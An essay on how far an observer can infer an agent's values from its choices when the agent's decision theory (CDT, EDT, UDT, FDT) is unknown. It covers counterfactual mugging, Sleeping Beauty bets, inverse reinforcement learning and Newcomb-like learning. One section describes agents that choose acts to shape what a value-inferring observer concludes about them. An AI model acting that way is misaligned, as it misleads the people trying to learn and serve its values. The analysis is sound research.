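Salonia argues that no observation could show that two people had the same preferences but optimised differently, because people who choose differently in the same problem have different preferences by definition. This is Binmore's view of payoffs applied to actions. A mentalist can reply that two people could want money equally even if only one of them asks what would happen if everybody did the same.

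Salonia's theorem is compatible with this description, because it represents utilities and universalisation separately. An observer could use Ramsey's gambles to show that two people had the same utilities for money, and then attribute any difference in how they played games to κ. Salonia allows that Roemer's point may come close to this. The remaining disagreement is over whether κ describes something the player wants. Roemer grants in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (Roemer 2020) that he had himself been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation is moral or, in some situations, rational.

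### Who should be compensated

Whether a choice reflects a decision rule or a moral preference matters for judging whether people are better off. According to Salonia, Roemer measures the welfare of Kantian optimisers by their material payoffs, since their preferences are selfish. Salonia objects that a universaliser may not have a consistent ranking of material outcomes, as his three-action game shows. He also argues that money can always compensate an ordinary player for giving up an action, but can't compensate a universaliser, who wants to act in a way that would be good if everyone did it. He suggests that her welfare should include some measure of her freedom to choose.

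Suppose someone secretly forbids Adam to play Dove. The payoffs are in euros, and Adam thinks Eve is equally likely to play Hawk or Dove. If κ is 0.6, Dove is worth 2.6 to him and Hawk 2.4. On Roemer's view, the ban doesn't harm him, because Hawk earns him €1 more than Dove whatever Eve does. If κ is instead part of what he wants, the ban leaves him 0.2 worse off.

Salonia's formula doesn't quite support his claim that money can't make up for this. A payment of €0.20 is enough if Adam imagines that everyone who plays Hawk would receive it. If he treats it as a private payment and leaves it out of the universalised case, it counts only in the part of the formula with weight 1 − κ, so he needs €0.50. Private payments are useless only when κ is 1.

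Adam might instead be an EDT agent with α = 0.6. If he is free to choose, he plays Dove and expects Eve to do the same with probability 0.8, so Dove is worth 2.6 to him, as before. The ban prevents him from acting on his own decision, so playing Hawk is no longer evidence about Eve. He still expects her to play Dove with probability 0.8, so Hawk now brings him €3.60. He is €1 better off and is owed nothing. The Adam who is owed €0.20 or €0.50 would also have chosen Dove if free to choose, and it would also have been worth 2.6 to him.

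## Agents that choose whole policies

Whether Adam is a universaliser or an EDT agent, he chooses one move for the game he is in, using what he knows at the time. An updateless agent works out which policy looks best before it has observed anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes. An observer usually sees only this action and, without knowing the rest of the policy, may think the agent wants to lose money.

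An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai developed, chooses a policy π to maximise

Σ P(w) · u(π, w).

Here w is a possible course of events, or branch. P(w) is the agent's probability for w before it observes anything, and u(π, w) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. The agent uses its observations to determine which part of the policy to carry out, but not to update the probabilities it uses to compare policies.

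Choosing a whole policy usually leads to the same acts as choosing after each observation. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if the forecast is rain will still want to take it when she hears the forecast, because what she does on rainy days doesn't affect her dry days. The expected utility sum then splits into one part for each observation, and the best policy consists of the best act for each. A UDT agent may choose differently when what happens in one branch depends on what she would do in another.

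### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the standard example. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
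|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays the $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse, because they already know they won't get the $10,000. An observer who sees an agent pay, and assumes that the agent updates on its observations, will infer that it prefers having $100 less or that it values the act of paying at more than $100. Either way, the observer will expect the agent to give $100 to other people who ask. The updateless agent has no reason to do so unless its winnings in some other branch depend on whether it pays them.

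Nesov excludes some ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and it heard about the game only after the toss, so it couldn't have committed itself beforehand. A CDT agent that knew about the game in advance would sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, and would then pay the $100 to avoid the larger loss. An observer who didn't know about the contract could mistake the CDT agent for an updateless one.

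A commenter on Nesov's post suggests a more ordinary case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You aren't there, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you to repay the $100. Many people would pay, but other commenters point out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the prize whether or not he thought you would repay him.

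Refusing is ambiguous too. Another commenter imagines No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. An updateless agent therefore pays only if p is below about 0.33, and it keeps using this p even after it meets Omega. To interpret a refusal, the observer has to know how likely the agent considered situations that never happened.

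An agent can also keep its original probabilities but choose one act at a time. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. One becomes the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns its role before choosing.

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
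| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

In the main formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT, the agent sets the output of its procedure only for the observation it has made. The procedure's output for "I am the guard" doesn't determine its output for "I am the inmate", so each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and defects. An observer who sees one of the copies defect therefore can't conclude that it follows CDT. An agent that chose a policy for both roles at once would cooperate in both and average 3.5 instead of −0.5. A commenter on the post notes that Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which avoids the problem.

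### Probability and concern

Suppose the observer knows that an agent is updateless. Its choices still don't show how likely it thinks each branch is, because it may also care about some branches more than others. If it multiplies the utility of everything in branch i by a degree of concern cᵢ, a policy is worth

Σ pᵢ · cᵢ · uᵢ(π).

As with state-dependent utility, only the product pᵢcᵢ affects the ranking of policies. Here are two agents that Omega might ask for money.

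| | Probability of heads | Probability of tails | Concern for heads | Concern for tails | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Second agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

The policy of paying is worth 4,950 to the first agent and 8,910 to the second, which is 1.8 times as much. The same ratio holds for every other policy, so the two agents always make the same choices. The observer can't tell them apart from their choices within a single branch either, because multiplying all the utilities in that branch by nine doesn't change their order.

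The difference matters to a helper who acts on the agent's behalf and knows more about the coin than the agent does. Suppose the helper knows that the coin is fair, and Omega asks for $50,000 on tails instead of $100. For the first agent, paying would risk $50,000 for an equal chance of $10,000, so the helper should refuse. The second agent was wrong about the coin. If the helper corrects its beliefs but not its concern, heads has a weight of 4.5 and tails a weight of 0.5. Paying is then worth 4.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 50,000 = 20,000, so the helper should pay.

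Choices do reveal the ratio of the products. If utility is linear in money and the weights are w_H and w_T, the agent will pay Omega up to 10,000 · w_H/w_T on tails. If Omega swaps the roles of heads and tails, the agent will pay up to 10,000 · w_T/w_H on heads. An agent that pays at most $5,000 in the first game should therefore pay up to $20,000 in the second. If it pays at most $5,000 in both, its weights aren't fixed. It apparently gives half weight to whichever branch it learns it isn't in, so it partly updates. An agent that updates completely pays nothing in either game.

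### Are probabilities a kind of caring?

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* suggests that an agent's probabilities may not be separable from its preferences. Dai considers four accounts of the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before observing anything. The first says that only one world is real and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. The second says that all of them are real and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third says that a world's probability measures how real it is. The fourth says that all possible worlds are real and a world's probability is how much the agent cares about it.

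Dai's main worry about all four accounts is arbitrariness. The starting probabilities are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular choice of them seems to contain information. For instance, an agent might give more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate, but which programs count as short depends on the choice of computer. Dai leans towards the fourth account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that it adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

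Philosophers of physics had proposed something similar. On Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the world. Hilary Greaves argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that an agent who accepts this has nothing to be uncertain about, but should care about all her future branches. The probabilities in a representation theorem can then measure how much she cares about each branch. *Probability in the Everett World* (Price 2006) describes David Deutsch's argument that a rational agent's credences in such a world should follow the Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities. If a similar argument also established how much an agent must care about each branch, an observer could take those weights from physics and infer only the utilities. Dai's account does not limit what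 an agent may care about in this way.

Several readers objected that Dai's account seems to permit wishful thinking, because if no fact settles which world is real, a person could choose to care only about worlds in which everything goes well. Dai replied that people do not have such preferences. He asked one critic whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds were real. The critic said he would have to think about it, but that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it had failed. The critic took this failure as evidence about which kind of world he was in, and such evidence is hard to describe as a fact about what he cares about.

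*terminal and instrumental beliefs* raises the related question of whether caring only about universes in which God exists is the same as being certain that God exists, and what it would mean if someone who cared this way lived in a universe without God. Her choices would be the same on either description. Surprise may not distinguish the two either, though one might expect evidence against God to surprise only someone who was certain. A commenter on *probabilities are not the right concept* suggests that even surprise reflects a bet, because anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means having spent that time on something else. If so, surprise could also depend on what people care about, since they have reason to plan more for the outcomes they care more about.

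If Dai is right, the observer hasn't missed any difference between the first and second agents in the table. The helper with the fair coin would then have no mistaken belief to correct and would have to treat both agents alike, but most people would probably say that one of the agents was wrong about the coin.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The agents so far made only one choice in each branch. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga brought into philosophy in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her only on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Halfers say her credence in heads should still be 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake up. Thirders say it should be 1/3, since only one of the three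 possible wakings happens on heads.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls offering bets the classical way to measure a degree of belief, but the bets Beauty accepts won't necessarily show which she is, because they also depend on her decision rule. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz considers a bet that wins her $60 on heads and costs her $40 at each waking on tails. Beauty can assume that she will make the same choice on both days. If she is a halfer who follows EDT, she counts both losses and values the bet at 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −$10. If she is a halfer who follows CDT instead, she holds her choice on the other day fixed and counts only the loss she would cause now, so she values the bet at 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = $10.

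Now reverse the bet, so that at each waking she can win W if the coin landed tails or lose L if it landed heads. A halfer who follows EDT values it at

½ · 2W − ½ · L,

and a thirder who follows CDT values it at

⅔ · W − ⅓ · L.

The EDT halfer and the CDT thirder both expect to gain from the bet when 2W is greater than L. The halfer doubles the prize because she expects to win it twice if the coin lands tails, while the thirder thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. The table also covers a variation in which the researchers offer the bet at every waking but settle only Monday's.

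| Beauty's credence and rule | Accepts if every bet counts | Accepts if only Monday's bet counts |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer, EDT | 2W > L | W > L |
| Thirder, CDT | 2W > L | W > L |
| Halfer, CDT | W > L | W > 2L |
| Thirder, EDT | 4W > L | 2W > L |

Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer's bets depend on her decision theory, and compared Beauty's two wakings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that we can't infer either Beauty's credence or her decision theory from her choices alone, because an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder generally make the same decisions.

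The observer might try to narrow the possibilities by assuming that Beauty can't be exploited. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock found one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 at even odds that the coin will land tails. At each waking, she bets $10 at even odds that it landed heads. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. A halfer who follows CDT will accept all of these bets if the bookmaker adds a few cents to each, but one who follows EDT will refuse the bets at the wakings. Briggs found another Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT and proved, under some further assumptions, that the other two combinations are safe. Assuming that Beauty can't be exploited therefore rules out only the combinations that the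 observer could already recognise from simple bets.

More complicated bets may reveal more about the agent. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) argues that in a variant of the problem, EDT agents will accept a losing set of bets whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that Beauty's choice is also evidence about what she would do with different but symmetrical information. If Briggs's result covers that variant, a CDT thirder would refuse at least one of the bets. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) discusses a game designed by Shaw, who argues that halfers choose correctly in it and thirders choose wrongly, under both CDT and EDT. Philosophers disagree about what such games prove about the correct credence, but to infer which credence an agent has, the observer only needs halfers and thirders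 to act differently.

Beauty might not be using a credence about the coin on waking at all. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which he describes as a version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind, has her choose the policy that she would have wanted on Sunday. She needs only the ordinary probability of the coin toss, her utilities, and the fact that she will choose alike at each waking. Armstrong offers her a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants as much money as possible in total, buying at price x is worth

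½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she pays up to about 67p. If she treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average winnings, buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she pays up to 50p. If she also includes one other person in the average, her limit is about 57p. As the number of other people grows, it approaches 67p.

Knowing that a person is selfish doesn't determine her price either. In another version of the problem, the researchers create one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and the person created on heads could be either her or her duplicate. She pays up to 67p if a world containing only her duplicate is worth nothing to her, but only up to 50p if she counts whoever exists on heads as herself.

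An observer who sees that Beauty will pay no more than 67p can't tell whether she is a CDT thirder, an EDT halfer or a policy chooser who cares about the total. A limit of 57p might come from an unusual credence or from concern for one other person. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* notes that betting odds became the standard indicator of credence because they are easier to observe. But Beauty's odds also depend on her decision rule and on whom she cares about.

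*probabilities are not the right concept* recommends asking which bet is on offer instead of choosing between halfers and thirders. This is enough for an observer who only wants to predict more bets of the same kind, but explaining why Beauty bets as she does still requires her credence, and philosophers have not agreed on what it should be. Ackermans (2026) offers a new argument against one kind of halfer in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*: if Beauty dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming and should fall below 1/2 when she learns that the researchers have woken her.

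### When the agent knows what its choices are for

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses only for the sake of the boxes, the coupon or the money. If it knows that someone will use its choices to infer its values, it has another reason to prefer one option over another.

*Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* describes an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, observed by an algorithm that interprets one-boxing as evidence that the agent dislikes money. Suppose a system will later use the inferred values to distribute wealth, giving the agent $5,000,000 if the algorithm infers that it likes money and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, two-boxing costs the agent $979,000 in expected winnings from the boxes but gains it $5,000,000 from the system, so the agent takes both boxes. The algorithm correctly infers that the agent likes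 money, but it would be wrong to predict that the agent will also take both boxes when unobserved.

More generally, an act now has two results: the outcome the observer has in mind and the conclusion the observer will draw. The agent maximises their combined value, but the ordinary reading of its choice leaves out the value of the conclusion. If the conclusion matters much more to them, agents who value the outcome quite differently will all choose the same act, and the observer can't learn from their choices how they value it. The observer can't just correct for this, because the agent's best act depends on how it expects to be read, and it may choose differently once it knows about the correction.

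If the observer intends to help, the agent may want to be understood, and will then choose whatever the observer is likely to interpret correctly. But if the observer is going to divide a fixed budget among several agents according to how much each seems to want, each has a reason to exaggerate. *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning* also warns that a powerful system that infers preferences from choices could make people less cooperative, because it might mistake their cooperation for indifference to their own payoffs.

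CDT agents also react to being observed, because their choices cause the observer's conclusions. But if a CDT agent is sure that nobody will find out about a choice, it chooses as it normally would, so the observer can learn from records made in secret. This may not work with an agent that chooses policies. If it thinks the observer can predict what it would do in private, it has a reason to adopt a policy that looks good in private as well.

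### What the observer can ask for

An observer can learn more by asking for a complete plan before anything happens. In counterfactual mugging, the observer would ask before the toss what the agent will do on tails, and make the answer binding. Updating and updateless agents face the same calculation before the toss. If they want money and care equally about both branches, they will all agree to pay, so the observer can study their utilities without knowing which kind they are. A complete plan also contains more information than a single act, since an agent that plans its answers to ten yes-or-no requests chooses one policy out of 1,024.

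The observer can then run the game again without binding the agent. An updateless agent carries out its plan and pays on tails, while CDT and EDT agents refuse. For Beauty, the observer would ask for her plan on Sunday, when halfers and thirders agree that heads has a probability of 1/2. If she cares about her total winnings, she will plan to accept the bet on tails whenever 2W is greater than L. If W is three quarters of L, a CDT halfer will plan to accept the bet but turn it down when she wakes, because she then requires W to be greater than L. EDT halfers and CDT thirders keep to the plan, so the observer still can't tell them apart.

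An observer can use a variation on Omega's game to test whether an agent updates, without knowing the agent's weights. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An updateless agent with linear utility will always pay unless it gives one branch more than 100 times the weight of the other. A CDT agent that learns how the coin landed before it chooses will refuse. An EDT agent might pay if it thinks paying is evidence of what it would have done in the other case.

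An experimenter can't separate probability from concern with any set of plans, or by paying the agent for accurate forecasts. Suppose the payments follow a quadratic score, under which an agent that cares equally about both branches does best by reporting its true credence. The payment for heads arrives in the heads branch, so an agent that cares more about that branch gives the payment the same extra weight as everything else there. The second agent in the earlier table believes heads has a probability of 0.1, but it does best by reporting 0.5.

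The observer therefore needs evidence about the agent's credences that doesn't come from stakes in the branches. If the agent has watched a thousand tosses of the coin and about half were heads, it is unlikely to put the odds at 1:9, so any lopsided weights probably reflect how much it cares about each branch. It can also help to ask the agent for its credences without paying for the answers. Suppose Beauty accepts bets on tails whenever 2W is greater than L. If she says on waking that heads has a probability of 1/2, her bets fit EDT, and if she says 1/3, they fit CDT. With either answer, she could instead be following Armstrong's theory and caring about her total winnings, and then her answer plays no part in her bets. Asking her on Sunday to choose a plan wouldn't rule this out, but asking how she reached her decision might, as long as nothing she wants depends on what the observer concludes.

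## Learning utilities when the decision rule is unknown

Sometimes an observer has only a record of what the agent did, and can't design the choices or question the agent about how it made them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which led to the wrong conclusion about the one-boxer earlier, works from such a record. It infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The method assumes that the agent wants to maximize the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm is given the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about which policy an agent with a given reward function would follow. It then looks for a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour under that model.

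Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on Occam's razor mostly argues that, when the designers don't know the right behavioural model, the algorithm could not learn it from the same record of choices it uses to infer the utility function.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore combines the agent's beliefs with its decision rule. They also assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

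Any reward function fits the data, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy no matter what reward function it receives. The proof uses no facts about the environment, so it also works when the environment contains a predictor.

An agent might take only the closed box when an accurate predictor has filled it, and take $1,000 whenever somebody offers it with no predictor involved. Each of these pairs of a decision rule and a utility function produces that policy.

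| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows EDT | More money is better |
| Follows CDT | More money is better, and one-boxing earns a bonus that depends on the predictor's accuracy |
| Picks the act that EDT ranks lowest | Less money is better |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Produces this policy regardless | 0 for everything |

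A behaviourist who only wants to predict the agent can use any row, but someone who wants to help it needs to know which row is right. If the first is right, the helper should give the agent money; if the third is right, the helper should take its money away; and if the last is right, nothing matters to the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this danger by regret, which is how much less reward a helper's policy earns than the best available policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the agent's behaviour.

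### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference might seem to rule out the last two rows of the table, which look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue as follows.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes one short instruction, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
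2. A few more instructions turn the policy into either of the last two rows. "Ignore the reward function and do this" is one, and "reward 1 for doing this" is another. These pairs are therefore within a few instructions of the simplest.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes very little. So the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

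The third step means that we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that loves money from one that hates money and is as bad as possible at avoiding it.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair for human beings is probably much more complex than the contrived ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of their behavior has to include the strength of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to separate bias from taste, and people disagree about where the line is. When Slovic and Tversky asked subjects about a well-known puzzle in choice under risk, the subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

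The conjecture may not hold for an artificial one-boxer. If a programmer wrote an EDT calculation and a counter for money, the first row of the table could be the shortest, but only by a few instructions, because the bonus in the second row adds just one short formula, 1,000,000(2q − 1), where q is the predictor's accuracy. Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a rigged language the true pair could be a single symbol, and they limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined. A reasonable language might have a built-in command for the effects of an intervention, which would shorten the CDT planner.

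### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be deduced from observation. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to algorithms.

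For the one-boxer, the observer needs two assumptions to single out the first row. Assuming that the agent likes money rules out the last three rows. To rule out the CDT planner with its bonus, the observer must also assume that the agent cares about money and not about how it gets it. The two-stage method, which measures utility with gambles before turning to Newcomb's problem, relies on similar assumptions. An agent that hated money and always chose the worse option by its own standards would make the same choices as a money-lover in all of Ramsey's gambles.

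A weaker assumption is that the agent is nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt that starts with a flexible, nearly rational model of the planner and adapts it to the data. With a one-boxer, though, the result may depend on which decision theory the designers start from. An algorithm that starts near CDT can fit one-boxing only by moving the planner model far from CDT or by changing the reward function, and the second may be easier.

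### Which mistakes do no harm

Every behavioural model is wrong to some extent. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) works out how much an observer could learn if the model were right, and which errors in the model would not change the observer's conclusions.

One common model is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. It takes action a with probability

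exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available, Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a and then acts optimally, and β measures how reliably it picks the better action. With two actions and β = 1, an agent that picks the first 73% of the time must value it about 1 unit more than the second, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. The mistakes are useful here. An agent that never made any would show only which action was better.

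Even if the Boltzmann model is perfectly accurate, the reward function is only partially identifiable, because several reward functions would produce the same policy. Skalse proves that these functions can differ in exactly two ways. One is potential shaping, which shifts reward between earlier and later steps so that every action available in a given state gains or loses the same amount. The other moves reward between an action's possible results without changing its expected reward. For example, an agent that gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if tails behaves exactly like one that gets 5 either way.

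Neither change affects how the agent ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched it, so Skalse regards the ambiguity as harmless there. It can matter in other environments. If the coin is replaced by one that lands heads 90% of the time, the toss is worth 9 to the first agent and 5 to the second, so the first prefers the toss to a certain 7 and the second prefers the 7. Skalse shows that no standard behavioural model guarantees that an inferred reward function will work in a new environment. Watching the agent in several environments can help, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed for a related model, but only when the behavioural model is known.

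Skalse defines when a wrong model is harmless by comparing the model the observer assumes with the one that produced the behaviour. The assumed model is robust to the difference if, for every true reward function, it can explain the resulting behaviour and leads the observer to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. For instance, an observer who has the wrong β gets every difference in value wrong by the same factor, which is harmless because it does not change the ranking of policies.

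Most errors are worse. A model on which the agent always acts optimally is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model and a similar one that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random are robust to some kinds, but neither is robust to even a slight error in the discount rate or in the probabilities of an action's results. These findings describe the worst case across all possible reward functions, so an observer may do better with a particular agent.

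### The decision rule as an error about chances

Skalse's theorems are relevant to decision theory, though they don't mention it, because Newcomb's problem can sometimes be written as an ordinary environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, notes that this is possible when the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is treated as leading to $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, and two-boxing as leading to $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. An EDT agent behaves like an ordinary maximiser that uses these probabilities. An observer who assumes CDT instead gives the closed box the same probability of being full whichever act the agent chooses. Assuming the wrong decision theory therefore amounts to giving the algorithm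 the wrong probabilities, which is the kind of error that the standard models can't tolerate.

The observer can infer the wrong utilities even with the right decision theory. Suppose a noisy EDT agent faces a predictor that is right 51% of the time, but the observer thinks the predictor is right only 50% of the time. If the agent values money linearly, one-boxing is worth $19,000 more to it than two-boxing, and the observer can infer this gap from how often the agent one-boxes. But the observer calculates that one-boxing should be worth $1,000 less. An error of one percentage point in the predictor's accuracy therefore leads the observer to attribute to the agent a $20,000 preference for the act of one-boxing.

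Skalse's theorems don't apply if the environment responds to the agent's whole policy and not just to the act. He lists environments that predict the agent's actions as a topic for future work. The impossibility result extends to every version of Newcomb's problem, but the results about what an observer can recover have been proved only for ordinary environments.

### Learning from close calls

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a simpler problem called inverse decision theory. An emergency doctor sees a patient's test results and decides whether to treat for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one has a cost of c, and failing to treat someone who is has a cost of 1 − c. If the results put the probability of a heart attack at q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c).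 The doctor should treat when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c),

which simplifies to q ≥ c. The observer only has to find the probability at which the doctor starts treating people.

If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, all doctors would make the same decisions and the observer would learn nothing about c. Uncertain cases make the doctor's preferences easier to identify. According to Laidlaw and Russell's theorem, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, after

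ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common borderline patients are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738. (The holiday lottery also relied on a close call.)

The method also works for some kinds of irrationality. If the observer knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, they can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements and look for the threshold as before. When the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the theorem requires a further technical condition.

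None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make assumptions strong enough to exclude the contrived planners. They assume that the doctor tries to minimise expected loss and that a right decision is always better than a wrong one. This rules out, for example, a doctor who wants patients to die but is very bad at causing their deaths.

They also assume that the chance of a heart attack, given the test results, is the same whatever the doctor decides. This is act-state independence, although they don't use the term. Newcomb's problem falls outside their framework for another reason: two-boxing pays more whether the closed box is full or empty, so one-boxing isn't the right decision in any state.

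A customs officer who decides which bags to search shows what can happen without independence. A needless search costs her 0.3 and missed contraband costs her 0.7, so she would normally search any bag with at least a 30% chance of containing contraband. But for one bag in five, a smuggler has correctly predicted her decision and packed contraband only if she won't search. For the other four, the chance of contraband is q, which she judges from the bag's appearance. If she follows EDT, the two options have these expected costs:

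Search: 0.3 × [0.2 + 0.8(1 − q)]

Don't search: 0.7 × [0.2 + 0.8q]

They are equal at q = 0.2. An observer who knows q but is unaware of the smugglers' predictions sees her start searching at 20% and concludes that a needless search costs her only 0.2. An observer who goes by what the bags turn out to contain finds contraband in 36% of the bags she lets through just below her threshold, but in only 16% of the bags she searches just above it. No single value of c fits both figures, so this observer can at least tell that something is wrong with the model.

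If the officer follows CDT, she can't settle on a decision about some bags, because whichever action she expects to take, the other looks better. With a bag where q = 0.25, if she expects to search it, the chance of contraband is 20% and searching isn't worthwhile. If she expects to let it through, the chance is 40% and she ought to search.

### What a trained agent settles on

Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if the agent would still approve of it after assuming it had made it. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no available action has a higher expected reward than the actions the policy takes. Neither of the officer's plans is ratifiable. If smugglers can predict how often she searches such bags but not which ones, then searching half of them is ratifiable, because the chance of contraband is then exactly 30% and both options have the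 same expected reward.

Bell and colleagues study how ordinary learning algorithms behave when the environment responds to their policy. Their example is self-driving cars. On any given day a careful car may do better than an aggressive one, but other drivers cut in front of these cars once they learn that the cars are always careful. The algorithms they study are value-based, meaning they keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

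In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, then on average

- one-boxing earns 10p;
- two-boxing earns 10p + 5;
- the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every value of p, so a learner that keeps trying both actions will two-box more and more often. Its winnings will fall until it always two-boxes and earns 5.

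Their theorem generalises the example. Suppose that a value-based learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value more and more reliably, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always two-boxing.

This result is too narrow to justify assuming that trained agents follow CDT. If the predictor forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, as in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the same learner finds that one-boxing earns far more, so it one-boxes. An observer would take it for a CDT agent in one version and an EDT agent in the other, although the algorithm and the reward function are identical.

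The amount of experimenting matters too. If a learner two-boxes for a long time, then one-boxes for a long time, and never experiments again, its average rewards will be about 5 for two-boxing and 10 for one-boxing, so it will keep one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cover such learners with a weaker condition, which requires only that all the actions a policy takes do equally well. A policy that always takes the same action therefore meets it automatically. They also mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. These learners usually end up with the policy EDT would recommend.

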